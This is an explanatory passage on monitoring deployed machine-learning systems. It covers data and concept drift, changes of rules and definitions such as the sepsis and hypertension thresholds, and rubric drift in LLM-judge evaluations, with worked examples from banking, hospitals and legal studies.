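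Suppose 80% of complaints and 20% of other messages contain angry words, and the system files every angry message as a complaint. In March, complaints are 10% of the mail, so 26% of messages are angry. In November, the share of angry messages is 32%.

| | March | November, assuming label shift | November, assuming data drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with angry words | 26% | 32% | 32% |
| Complaints as a share of all mail | 10% | 20% | 12% |
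| Complaints as a share of angry messages | 31% | 50% | 31% |

The inputs fit both explanations equally well. Garg and colleagues prove that no single method can be right in both cases. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) relaxes the assumptions somewhat by letting the labels and a few features shift together, but it still has to limit how much can change. The bank would need labels, or good knowledge of the cause, to decide which assumption to make.

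### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Several commercial and academic tools estimate accuracy without labels, starting from the model's confidence. A classifier is calibrated if, when it gives messages a 90% chance of being complaints, about 90% of them are. If the 2,000 flagged messages have an average calibrated confidence of 0.9, the expected number of real complaints is 1,800.

Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, estimates accuracy as the share of new messages on which the system's confidence exceeds a threshold. If the system was right about 92% of a labelled test set, the operator sets the threshold at the confidence level that 92% of the test messages exceed, say 0.7. If only 88% of new messages exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 88%. Across a range of image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier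 methods.

In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024) add a correction for data drift. They reweight the old labelled items to match the new inputs, recalibrate the model's confidence with those weights and calculate its expected performance. On more than 900 combinations of datasets and models built from US census data, this method gave better estimates than the others they tested.

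These tools are useful for data drift because they estimate how much a change in inputs has hurt accuracy. But they work only if there is no concept drift. When only 60% of flagged messages are complaints, the model's confidence scores stay the same, so the estimate is still 90%. Białek and colleagues state that P(Y|X) must stay the same, and they prove that the error in estimated accuracy can't exceed the calibration error. That bound helps little here, because the calibration error among the flagged messages has grown to 30 points, and measuring it takes labels. Kivimäki (2025) gives the same warning about concept drift in a slide from *Confidence-based monitoring*. A bank that puts such an estimate on its dashboard should state next to it that the estimate assumes no concept drift.

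### Detectors that use labels

When labels are available, the simplest thing to monitor is the error rate. Gama and colleagues describe a control chart like those factories use. After n labelled items, the chart shows the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest. The chart gives a warning when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus twice the stored s, and an alarm when it reaches the stored p plus three times the stored s.

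Suppose staff check 1,000 of the system's sorting decisions and find 5% of them wrong. The standard deviation is 0.69 percentage points, so the warning line is at 6.4% and the alarm line at 7.1%. If the true error rate then doubles to 10%, the warning comes after about 165 more checks and the alarm after about 395, which is roughly a week's work at 400 checks a week. If staff had checked 10,000 decisions before the error rate rose, instead of 1,000, the alarm would take about 960 more checks, because the new errors would be averaged over a longer history.

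ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, deals with this by discarding old results. It keeps a window of recent results and compares the averages of an older and a newer part. If the averages differ by more than a set amount, it reports a change and drops the older part. In the form that Gama and colleagues give, the amount is:

ε = √( ln(4|W|/δ) / 2m )

Here |W| is the number of results in the window, m is the harmonic mean of the sizes of the two parts, and δ controls the risk of a false alarm. With 1,000 results in each part and the suggested δ of 0.2, the averages must differ by 7.3 points. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, ADWIN would need about 2,300 labels on each side of the change, and collecting the new labels would take nearly six weeks. However, ADWIN does not require the data to have a particular shape, and the point where it cuts the window indicates roughly when the change happened.

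A rising error rate doesn't prove concept drift, since data drift such as the growth in app messages can raise it too. Comparing errors within each channel helps, but the mix of cases within a channel can also change. Standard two-sample tests can't test P(Y|X) directly, so Dolin and colleagues suggest testing for label shift first and, if there is none, testing whether the joint distribution of inputs and labels has changed. For hospitals, Rotalinti and colleagues propose the more practical approach of checking whether performance has fallen, then looking at the patients and measurements, then reviewing how staff assign labels. They describe this as a way to prioritise likely causes. How much of a decline each cause accounts for remains an open problem.

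The error rate can also stay flat during concept drift. If the messages about two fees stop being complaints, while other messages that the system wrongly flagged become complaints, the new errors may offset the ones that disappear. Sanderink cites a proof by Hinder and colleagues that no detector based on a model's losses alone can catch every drift.

Labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to detect drift with fewer of them. In simulations reported in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026), a test that used labelled data detected concept drift considerably better when it also used unlabelled data and a model's predictions. Other methods choose which items to label. *Time to Retrain?* warns that selection rules tied to particular metrics can break when the data or the model's design changes, which is a good reason to label at least some items at random.

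### Calibration drift in hospital risk models

For a model that predicts risks, a calibration check is the equivalent of an error rate. The simplest version compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the event. Another check is the calibration slope, which tests whether the predictions are spread out correctly, as *Perioperative risk scores* explains. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, for instance close to 100% for patients whose real risk is 75%.

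Hospitals often report only discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients who have the event above those who don't. This can hide serious errors in the predicted risks themselves. If a new treatment halves everyone's risk, the sickest patients still rank first, so the discrimination score barely moves even though every prediction is now twice as high as it should be.

Something similar happened to EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) summarises its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the model predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. At the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its discrimination score did not decline systematically, varying between 0.79 and 0.85.

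Predicted risk rose because the patients had become older on average, but deaths fell, most likely because care had improved. This looks like data drift and concept drift together. Anyone monitoring only the inputs would have had reason to think that mortality was rising.

Models of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals show the same pattern. Researchers built them on admissions from 2003 and followed them to 2012. Discrimination stayed at around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared seven kinds of model and found that calibration got worse in all of them, though less in random forests and neural networks than in regressions. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, describes a study of hospital readmissions with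 the opposite result, in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 and tree-based models fell to between 0.88 and 0.93. Choosing a particular type of model therefore does not remove the need to check it.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. For every 100 patients, of whom about 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the training period.

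Calibration checks are still not routine. A 2026 review, *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, cites an earlier review that found calibration seldom reported. It concludes that when a model moves to a new hospital, recalibrating it locally matters more than a complex design. The checks also need a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 events. At a death rate of 2.8%, that means about 3,600 to 7,100 operations, which would take a single hospital years to collect.

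### The sepsis alert of 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software. Nurses had reported that it was producing too many alerts three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. According to Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often meant COVID-19.

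*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured sepsis alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. From three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

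The study didn't measure whether the alerts were accurate, so its figures can't establish whether the case is an example of concept drift, though people often cite it as one. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker, so even a perfectly accurate model might have raised more alerts. Data drift and concept drift probably both contributed. The change was visible in the alert data, where alerts more than doubled as a share of patients, but the hospital acted because of nurses' reports.

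Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. It ranked patients better than the original at all four sites, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. But catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so the same score meant different things at different sites. Only 13 to 26% of the patients flagged at those thresholds had sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

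That study also shows how hard it is to get a label that the model hasn't influenced. To count as having sepsis, a patient needed signs of organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, and the researchers inferred suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders. The share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its historical level after the new model's introduction, which suggests the effect was small but doesn't rule it out.

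### Labels that arrive late, or only for some cases

Labels may arrive for only some items, besides arriving late, as *STUDD* (2021) points out. Partial labels can be worse than late ones, because a system's own decisions often determine which labels are missing.

Lending is the standard example. Suppose a bank refuses a group of applicants because its model gives them a 20% chance of default. Wages then rise, and these applicants' real risk falls to 8%. The bank hasn't lent to them, so its repayment records don't show the change. If the loans it did make perform as predicted, the model will look accurate even while the bank rejects people who would have repaid.

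Complaints that the mail-sorting system misses are similarly hard to detect. Complaint handlers read the 2,000 messages it flags each week and soon notice the ones that aren't complaints, but nobody checks the other 18,000 for complaints. If 1% of those are complaints, the system misses 180 a week, and the bank will learn of them only if the customers write again.

In medicine, a correct prediction can prevent the event it predicts. For example, a model might predict a 40% risk of illness for each of 100 patients. If an alert leads doctors to treat them and the treatment prevents half the cases, 20 become ill instead of 40. The model now appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two, although it was right about the risk without treatment. If engineers recalibrate it to 20%, similar patients may fall below the threshold for treatment, and then 40 in every 100 will become ill. The underlying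 difficulty, which Van Calster and colleagues describe, is that nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* predicts the same problem for T-MACS, an algorithm for heart problems in emergency patients, because using it changes the link between the predictors and the outcome.

### Random audits, holdouts and proxy outcomes

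The bank's remedy is to audit a random sample of the messages that the system didn't flag. Each message is quick to check, but the sample must be large. If 1% of unflagged messages are complaints, an audit of 400 will find about four, which is consistent with a true rate between 0.3% and 2.6%. The bank would need to read roughly 1,000 messages to have a four in five chance of noticing a rise from 1% to 2%. At two minutes each, that would take about 33 hours.

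A lender can do something similar by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it approves one in 20, it counts each of those loans as 20 when it estimates the default rate. But if it lends £5,000 to each of 100 such people, 30 default, and it recovers 40% of what they owe, it loses £90,000. A default also damages the borrower's credit record and may leave them in debt for years. A lender should therefore restrict the experiment to applicants just below the cut-off who can afford the loan, although it will then learn nothing about the rest.

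The equivalent in a hospital is a holdout, in which the system calculates a score for every patient but hides the alert for a random few. Their outcomes show how the predictions perform under ordinary care. Hiding an alert is hard to justify if doctors already know that it saves lives, but Wong and colleagues noted in 2021 that sepsis warning systems had not reliably improved patients' outcomes. An ethics committee would still need to review the plan and set a point at which to stop. Running a new model silently before launch avoids withholding an alert already in use, but it can't detect drift after launch.

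A proxy outcome is an early sign of the real one, such as a missed payment in the first three months of a loan, or a customer who writes again within two weeks. Sanderink tested the idea on a model that ranked up to 100 US shares by expected return. Checking the rankings against partial returns, before the period was over, warned of failures a median of 25 trading days sooner than a slow average of completed results. These were simulations on historical data, and earlier warnings don't necessarily lead to better decisions. When Sanderink used completed results to decide when to stop trading, the return relative to risk was lower than with no stopping rule (a Sharpe ratio of 1.88 against 2.73).

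The link between a proxy and the real outcome can also drift. If the bank starts offering payment holidays, fewer borrowers will miss an early payment, whether or not the default rate changes. The bank has to keep comparing the proxy with final outcomes as they arrive, and be wary of the proxy whenever it changes its policies.

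## Change of standard: when the rule changes

The right answer can change because of events such as billing faults, new treatments and rising wages, or because an authority amends a rule. Suppose the invented bank owes a customer £37.40 in fees and interest, and its rule requires a reply to state any refund. The regulator then amends the rule so that, from 1 September, a reply must also explain how the bank calculated the amount. A letter that offers £37.40 without the calculation meets the standard on 31 August and breaches it the next day, although the customer, her message and her account have not changed.

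*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) classifies such changes separately, as "definition-level shifts", because they alter what the data mean.

### Whether this is only concept drift

Mathematically, a change of standard is concept drift, because an amended rule changes P(Y|X) just as a new disease does. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), which studies automated comment moderation, counts a change in what moderators consider abusive as real concept drift. Andrew Ng, in *Developing AI Products Part 5*, lists "changing requirements" separately but says they sometimes show up as concept drift. His example is a system that flags workers who spend more than five seconds in a dangerous area without a hard hat. A new safety requirement then cuts the limit to three seconds.

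A separate name is useful in practice because a regulator publishes its amendments, whereas nobody announced that the statement layout would change what customers meant by two fees. The bank can therefore record which version of the rule applies to each reply instead of having to infer the change from a rising error rate.

Waiting for errors before retraining makes models less accurate after a rule change. Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, revised the rules that defined the right answers in four datasets, covering payments, census records, network security and a graph. Models left unchanged got 82.7% of answers right under the new rules. Accuracy rose to 87.6% when models were retrained after an alarm from ADWIN, a windowed drift detector, and to 92.8% when the new rules were applied to every old record before retraining.

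That last method works because people can usually correct old labels after a rule change. A complaint handler can check a reply from March against the September version of the rule. After concept drift, correcting old labels is often impossible. For example, nobody can find out whether a patient from 2003 would have had the same outcome under today's treatments.

Retraining on uncorrected old labels can make matters worse. Suppose the regulator widens the definition of "complaint" to include messages about minor inconvenience. The bank has 3,000 old messages of this kind labelled "other mail", and staff have labelled 300 new ones as complaints. Only 9% of these 3,300 messages are labelled as complaints, so a model trained on all of them will file the next one as other mail. Adding another year of old messages would lower that percentage further.

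### Why the dashboard stays at 95%

In September, the bank scores 1,000 replies with a rubric that staff wrote in March, and 950 pass, so the dashboard shows the usual 95%. But 250 of those offer a refund without showing the calculation, which the amended rule requires. Only 700 replies meet that rule, a true pass rate of 70%. At 20,000 replies a week, about 6,000 breach the standard, while the dashboard figure implies 1,000.

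The usual cross-checks don't detect the change, because they test only whether two sources follow the same rule. If engineers suspect the judge, they may compare its verdicts with labels that complaint handlers gave to replies in March. The two agree, because the handlers applied the old rule too. The system's drafts also agree with the approved model letters, because staff approved those letters under the old rule.

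*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a related pattern. When reviewers agree closely with one another but often differ from the experts' reference labels, they may all be misunderstanding the policy in the same way. The bank is worse off because its reference labels contain the same mistake.

A language model may also have learned the old rule in training. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three assistants on Indian contract law. They scored between 80% and 100% on two sets of ten cases about settled doctrine. On ten cases about a 2018 amendment and related developments, ChatGPT scored 70%, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. Ten cases is a small sample, but the errors tended to repeat the reasoning that courts used before the amendment. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found a similar pattern with 512 medical questions whose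 answers had changed. Eight models scored higher when graded against the outdated answers than against the current ones. A judge built on such a model might approve an outdated reply even if the rubric did not address the point.

Checks on cited sources can also miss a change in the rule. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 13 models questions from Thai court cases, along with either the law in force when the case was decided or the current text of the same sections. Where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, using the current text lowered answer quality by 0.45 points out of 10. The score for citing the right sections, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.04, so a rubric based on correct section numbers would have barely registered the difference. Of the 53 legal benchmarks the paper examined, nine record which version of a statute an answer relies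 on, and none grades models on it.

### Sepsis and blood pressure

Doctors used to define sepsis as an infection with signs of inflammation throughout the body, such as an abnormal temperature or heart rate. Sepsis-3, the definition introduced in 2016, instead requires an infection and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ failure, as *Early Detection of Sepsis With Machine Learning Techniques* explains. A patient with pneumonia, a fever and a fast pulse, without organ damage, could meet the old definition but not the new one.

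US hospitals still use several definitions of sepsis for different purposes. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the newer version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits without showing the results to doctors, then graded the same predictions against three definitions. Precision here is the share of flagged visits that met the definition, at thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

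| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Every row uses the same model and the same patients. If a hospital switched from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1, the model's AUROC would rise but its precision would fall by two fifths, so the model would seem to have improved or deteriorated depending on which metric the hospital watched. The team looked for drift from week to week and found none. A real change of definition may be coming, because a proposed national measure of hospital deaths is based on the surveillance definition, and a revised version of that definition is also under consideration.

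The number of labels that a new definition changes depends on the patients. In *Validation of SeptiCyte RAPID to Discriminate Sepsis from Non-Infectious Systemic Inflammation*, which tested a diagnostic for sepsis in intensive care, 256 of 267 patients already scored two or more on the organ-failure scale, so requiring organ failure could exclude very few of them. Hospitals also have to turn a definition into a database query. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) reports that small differences at this step greatly affect predictive performance.

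The effect of a redefinition also depends on what the system predicts. In 2017, two US heart associations lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. In *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, Muntner and colleagues applied both guidelines to the same national survey. The share of US adults with high blood pressure rose from 31.9% to 45.6%. A classifier that applied the old threshold perfectly would still match every old label but find only 70% of the people who have the condition under the new one. The share of adults for whom the guidelines recommend drugs rose only from 34.3% to 36.2%, so a system that records diagnoses would need far more correction than one that suggests who should start treatment.

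### Changes without a clean switch

Suppose the ombudsman decides that a "clear" explanation must let the customer check the refund herself. The bank's replies now need calculations, even though the regulator hasn't amended the rule. The bank should treat the decision as a new version of the standard and record its date. That date is less definite than an amendment's, because an ombudsman usually explains what the rule already required, so earlier replies may also have been wrong. Where the standard exists mainly in reviewers' judgement, as it often does in comment moderation, there may be no date to record, and "concept drift" is then a fair description.

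Stricter enforcement raises the cost of a wrong answer without changing which answer is right, as when a regulator starts to fine firms for a breach it used to overlook.

Two authorities may define the same thing differently at the same time. *Projection of new thresholds for hypertension to outpatient clinic patients* applied European and US thresholds to the same 372 patients at a hospital clinic. Of these, 277 had high blood pressure under the European guideline and 339 under the US one. Authorities within a country can also disagree. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists has kept the 140/90 threshold for pregnancy. *Prevalence of Hypertension Among Pregnant Women* found that, in one US health system, the lower threshold raised the prevalence of hypertensive disorders by 17.8% and better identified women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication. This is evidence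 about which rule is better, but a hospital can't measure compliance until it chooses one. Each label therefore needs the name of the authority as well as a date.

An old rule may also still govern old cases. In a 2014 Thai case, a woman claimed a lump sum from the social security fund after her sister's death. The court refused because the law did not then list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, and a model using the current text wrongly answered that she could claim. Of the 156,650 Thai decisions that Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked, 50.7% cite law that has since changed.

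Models are often inaccurate on superseded rules. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models were only 25 to 54% as accurate on earlier versions of medical guidelines as on current ones. Deleting the old rule from every prompt and rubric on the day of the change can therefore cause new errors.

Suppose the bank's amendment applied only to complaints received from 1 September. Staff would send replies under both rules for weeks. Once the new rule covered 40% of replies, the correct overall score would be 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 70 = 85%, and it would fall towards 70% as the old complaints ran out. On a chart, this would look like incremental drift, even though the system hadn't changed. Separate scores for the two rules would stay flat at 95% and 70%.

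A new guideline can also change the data by changing what doctors do. Butler and colleagues imagine a lung cancer screening programme that opens to a wider range of ages and to people who have never smoked. Doctors then find some cancers earlier, before the patients have lost much weight, so the typical lung cancer patient looks different in the records. Here the standard changes on a specific date, but the drift follows over months or years. Relabelling old records cannot correct for it, because those records describe patients found and treated under the old guideline. The hospital has to keep collecting outcomes after the change.

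### Tracing each check to a clause

When a rule changes, the bank needs to know which checks depend on it. A table can record this, here with invented clause numbers.

| Check in the rubric | Clause and version | Applies to replies sent |
|---|---|---|
| States whether the bank upholds the complaint | 4(a), version 1 | From 1 January |
| Gives reasons for the decision | 4(b), version 1 | From 1 January |
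| States the amount of any refund | 4(c), version 1 | 1 January to 31 August |
| States the amount and shows the calculation | 4(c), version 2 | From 1 September |
| No check | 4(d), version 1 (reply promptly) | From 1 January |

The last row shows a clause that the rubric doesn't cover. A check with no clause beside it would be one that staff had added for their own reasons. The dates also let the bank tell a supervisor in November which checks applied to a reply from March.

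The table is useful only if someone hears about the amendment, which can take a lot of reading. Since 2002, Thailand has published 1,031 acts of parliament, 55% of which amended or repealed earlier ones, and 7,739 royal decrees and ministerial regulations, according to Akarajaradwong and colleagues. Together that is about one a day. Few would affect any one bank. If a whole department is responsible for tracking them, each member can assume that a colleague is doing it, so a named person should follow the regulator's notices and the ombudsman's decisions. That person should also have the authority to mark a score on the dashboard as out of date.

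Software can highlight the words that changed, but a person has to judge whether the change matters. Akarajaradwong and colleagues sorted by hand 759 test items whose underlying law had been amended. In 331 of them only the wording had changed, and using the new text did not hurt the models' performance, even when the edit was long. A short edit can matter more, as when an amendment to Thailand's bankruptcy law replaced a reference to "the two preceding sections" with a reference to one of them, and some good-faith buyers lost their protection.

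### Relabelling old items and updating the system

At Pinterest, every label belongs to a fixed version of the policy. When the policy changes, specialists relabel the reference set under the new version. Before changing any reviewer's instructions, the team compares the two sets of labels to see how many items changed label and in which direction. It then grades human and automated reviewers against the new labels only. The old labels are still correct records of the old policy, and the bank would need labels like these for any complaint that the old rule still governs.

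A rule change rarely requires people to relabel everything. If a rule that flagged payments above 5,000 now flags those above 3,000, only the labels of payments between the two amounts can change. In Lamaakal's tests, an average of 10.8% of records needed a new label. A method that traced each old label to the conditions behind it reprocessed 14.7% of records and caught 94.6% of the labels that had changed. The resulting model was 92.3% accurate, almost as accurate as with full relabelling. For the bank, only replies that offer money are affected. If 400 of the 1,000 replies offer money, and each takes three minutes to read, reading them would take 20 hours.

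Lamaakal's method is automatic only where a computer can apply the rule, and it refers ambiguous cases to people. A computer can check whether a payment exceeds 3,000, but someone who handles complaints and understands the amendment has to judge whether an explanation is clear. It's worth having two such people label some of the same replies to see how often they agree. Tian and colleagues treat low agreement as a sign that the policy is ambiguous or the training has failed. The bank would want to settle either problem before relying on the new labels.

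The system also has to follow the new rule. In older moderation systems, people labelled examples under a policy and engineers trained classifiers on them, so a change of policy could mean retraining several classifiers. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes the resulting choice between applying a policy late, applying it quickly with mistakes, and sending much more work to human reviewers. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), staff put the policy directly into a language model's instructions. *Case as Judge* (2026) keeps the policy in a library of example cases, which staff can update without retraining the model.

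These methods are faster, but a model that has the new text may still apply it incompletely. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to medical guidelines, giving the models both the old recommendation and the updated evidence. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9% into its advice. The smaller model studied most closely often left out conditions or gave a recommendation the wrong strength. Telling it to prioritise the revised evidence cut the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not significantly increase the share that fully incorporated the change. A language model did most of the grading, though two clinicians who reviewed 300 answers also found a large gap between recognising a revision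 and applying it.

A rubric for an amended rule therefore needs to check for answers that still follow the old one, especially when the amendment removes something. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug. A 2024 European guideline recommended considering it for some patients with advanced urothelial (urinary tract) cancer. The 2025 version dropped the drug after it lost its US approval for that cancer. A rubric that only checked whether an answer mentioned the remaining treatments would pass an answer that still recommended the drug alongside them.

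## Rubric drift: when the rubric departs from the standard

A rubric can drift from the standard when the standard changes and nobody updates the rubric. For example, after a guideline changes, an old rubric may still pass an answer that recommends a withdrawn drug. Drift can also happen when people edit the rubric while the standard stays the same. When staff at the hypothetical bank delete the check on reasons, the pass rate rises the following week, although the replies are no better.

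Rubric drift is a growing gap between what the rubric rewards and what the standard requires. A rubric that has never covered promptness has a gap, but it hasn't drifted unless the gap widens. To measure the gap, the bank needs replies that qualified people have labelled against the standard itself. It can then track two rates: the share of correct replies that pass the rubric, and the share of flawed replies that fail it. The rubric has become too strict if the first rate falls and too lenient if the second falls, and both can happen at once.

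A drifted rubric may describe better work than the standard does. If staff add a check that every reply recommends a budgeting tool, some customers will benefit. But the standard doesn't require that recommendation, so a score of 80% no longer means that a fifth of replies breach the standard.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a different problem, *semantic drift*, in which criteria keep their wording but change in meaning as a model adapts to them during training. The survey proposes scoring a fixed set of responses at intervals and measuring drift as 1 minus the correlation between the new and original scores. It leaves validating this measure to future work. The measure would miss a uniform shift, because the correlation would still be 1 if every score rose by the same amount.

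### How the gap grows

The simplest way for a rubric to drift is through an edit that adds or drops a requirement. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists faults that such edits can introduce, including adding a requirement that isn't in the task, requiring one method where several would work, and omitting a requirement. For example, a rubric for a program that reads a data file shouldn't require a particular software library. At the bank, changing "states the amount of any offer" to "states the amount in the first sentence" would fail good letters that state the amount later.

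Criteria can also change to fit the outputs that graders see. If many drafts say that the bank reached its decision "following a review", graders may come to accept this as a reason, and someone may eventually add it to the rubric as an example of a pass.

Changing how the pipeline combines the answers can have the same effect, even if the checks themselves stay the same. Suppose 384 of the bank's 400 sampled replies pass every check, for a score of 96%. The system then gets worse, and 60 of 400 replies fail, 44 of them on only one check each. The score should drop to 85%. But if the committee has meanwhile decided to allow one failed check per reply, only 16 replies fail and the dashboard still shows 96%.

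Finally, the standard may change while the rubric stays the same, for example when a rule is amended. A related problem arises when neither changes but engineers tune the system to pass the rubric. Drafts might start to say, "We uphold your complaint because we found it to be justified," which a judge could accept as a reason. This is a change to the system, but it makes an existing gap in the rubric matter more.

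### Reports with planted flaws

Asgari and colleagues directly tested how much a rubric's content matters, using computer-security reports. They invented 12 cloud-computing environments, each with an inventory of its settings and two planted security problems. In one, a company's payroll files are open to the public, and the storage account that holds them keeps no log of who reads them. For each environment, the team prepared two correct reports and four with one flaw each: a missed problem, an invented problem, a problem on the wrong account, or an exaggerated consequence. They therefore had 24 reports known to be correct and 48 known to be flawed.

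They then kept the judge and the reports fixed and changed the rubric. The share of correct reports that passed ranged from 2% to 100%. The 100% came from asking the judge for a verdict without giving it any checks. This was too lenient to be useful, because the judge also passed every report that had missed a problem.

The six handwritten checks per environment passed nearly all correct reports and failed every flawed one. The twelve generated checks also failed every flawed report, but they passed almost no correct ones because they required extras such as a recommendation to turn off public access. Rewriting either set of checks as a paragraph, or scoring each check from 1 to 5, changed the share of correct reports that passed by at most about four percentage points.

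Adding checks didn't always make a rubric reject more correct reports. Going from two handwritten checks to six raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52.1% to 100%, while the share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8%. With the generated list, 20.8% of correct reports passed under the first four checks and 2.1% under the first eight.

The passing threshold also made a large difference. The team tried a general scale from 1 to 5 in place of specific checks. The judge passed 95.8% of reports that had missed a problem when the threshold was 3, 58.3% when it was 4, and none when it was 5. But with a threshold of 5, judges also failed many correct reports. Of three Claude models, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. A committee that moves a threshold by one point may therefore change the standard it enforces far more than it realises.

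The team repeated the work on two public datasets with human labels. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the conversation. RAGTruth contains answers and news summaries, labelled for claims that their sources don't support. Here a language model wrote ten general checks for each dataset, in order of importance.

| Checks used | SummEdits: consistent summaries passed | SummEdits: inconsistent summaries caught | RAGTruth: faithful responses passed | RAGTruth: unfaithful responses caught |
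|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (verdict only) | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| First 3 | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| First 6 | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| All 10 | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

On SummEdits, each extra check caught a few more bad summaries but also failed a few more good ones. On RAGTruth, increasing the number of checks from three to ten failed almost half of the faithful responses that had previously passed, but caught only 2.5 percentage points more of the unfaithful ones. One check, which forbade conclusions beyond what the source directly supports, failed more than half of the faithful answers to questions.

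A question about why Oracle had two chief executives shows what went wrong. According to the passages, the founder had stepped down and named two successors. Human annotators accepted a response that gave this as the reason, but the judge failed it on two of the ten checks for drawing an inference. When the judge read the same ten checks as a single paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0% of faithful responses, because one borderline inference no longer caused an otherwise sound answer to fail.

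### What a validation score can hide

When an output must pass every check, small errors in individual checks compound, and the rubric can become much too strict without anyone noticing. Suppose a bank starts with four checks, each of which wrongly fails 5% of good outputs independently of the others, and adds another such check each month for six months. The share of good outputs that pass falls from 81% to about 60%, but each addition lowers it by only three or four points, so no single one looks like the cause. In practice, across 12 versions of the cloud-security rubrics, multiplying the pass rates of the individual checks predicted the overall pass rate for correct reports to within two points.

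Testing the judge and rubric on labelled examples should expose the problem, but accuracy, the usual summary figure, can conceal it. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so it depends on the mix of examples, and test sets built by planting defects often contain few correct outputs. One generated rubric caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. On a set that is 90% flawed, its accuracy is 0.9 × 98.6 + 0.1 × 5.6, or about 89%. The handwritten rubric, which caught 83.3% of flawed reports and passed 97.2% of correct ones in this larger collection, would score 85%. On a set with equal numbers of each, the generated rubric's accuracy falls to 52%, close to chance.

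A test set drawn from real traffic has the opposite bias. If 95% of the bank's replies are good, a rubric that passes every reply is 95% accurate. Reporting the two rates separately avoids both mistakes.

Even a carefully chosen benchmark may not cover the cases that matter. *When Rubrics Backfire* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, found that rubric edits could lower a judge's accuracy on target tasks by up to 27.9% while benchmark performance held steady. The edits passed standard validation, looked natural and kept the original criteria. The figure is a maximum, so a bank can't use it to estimate the likely damage from a routine edit. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that once developers have used the edited rubric to train a model, restoring the old rubric does not undo the change in the model's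 behaviour.

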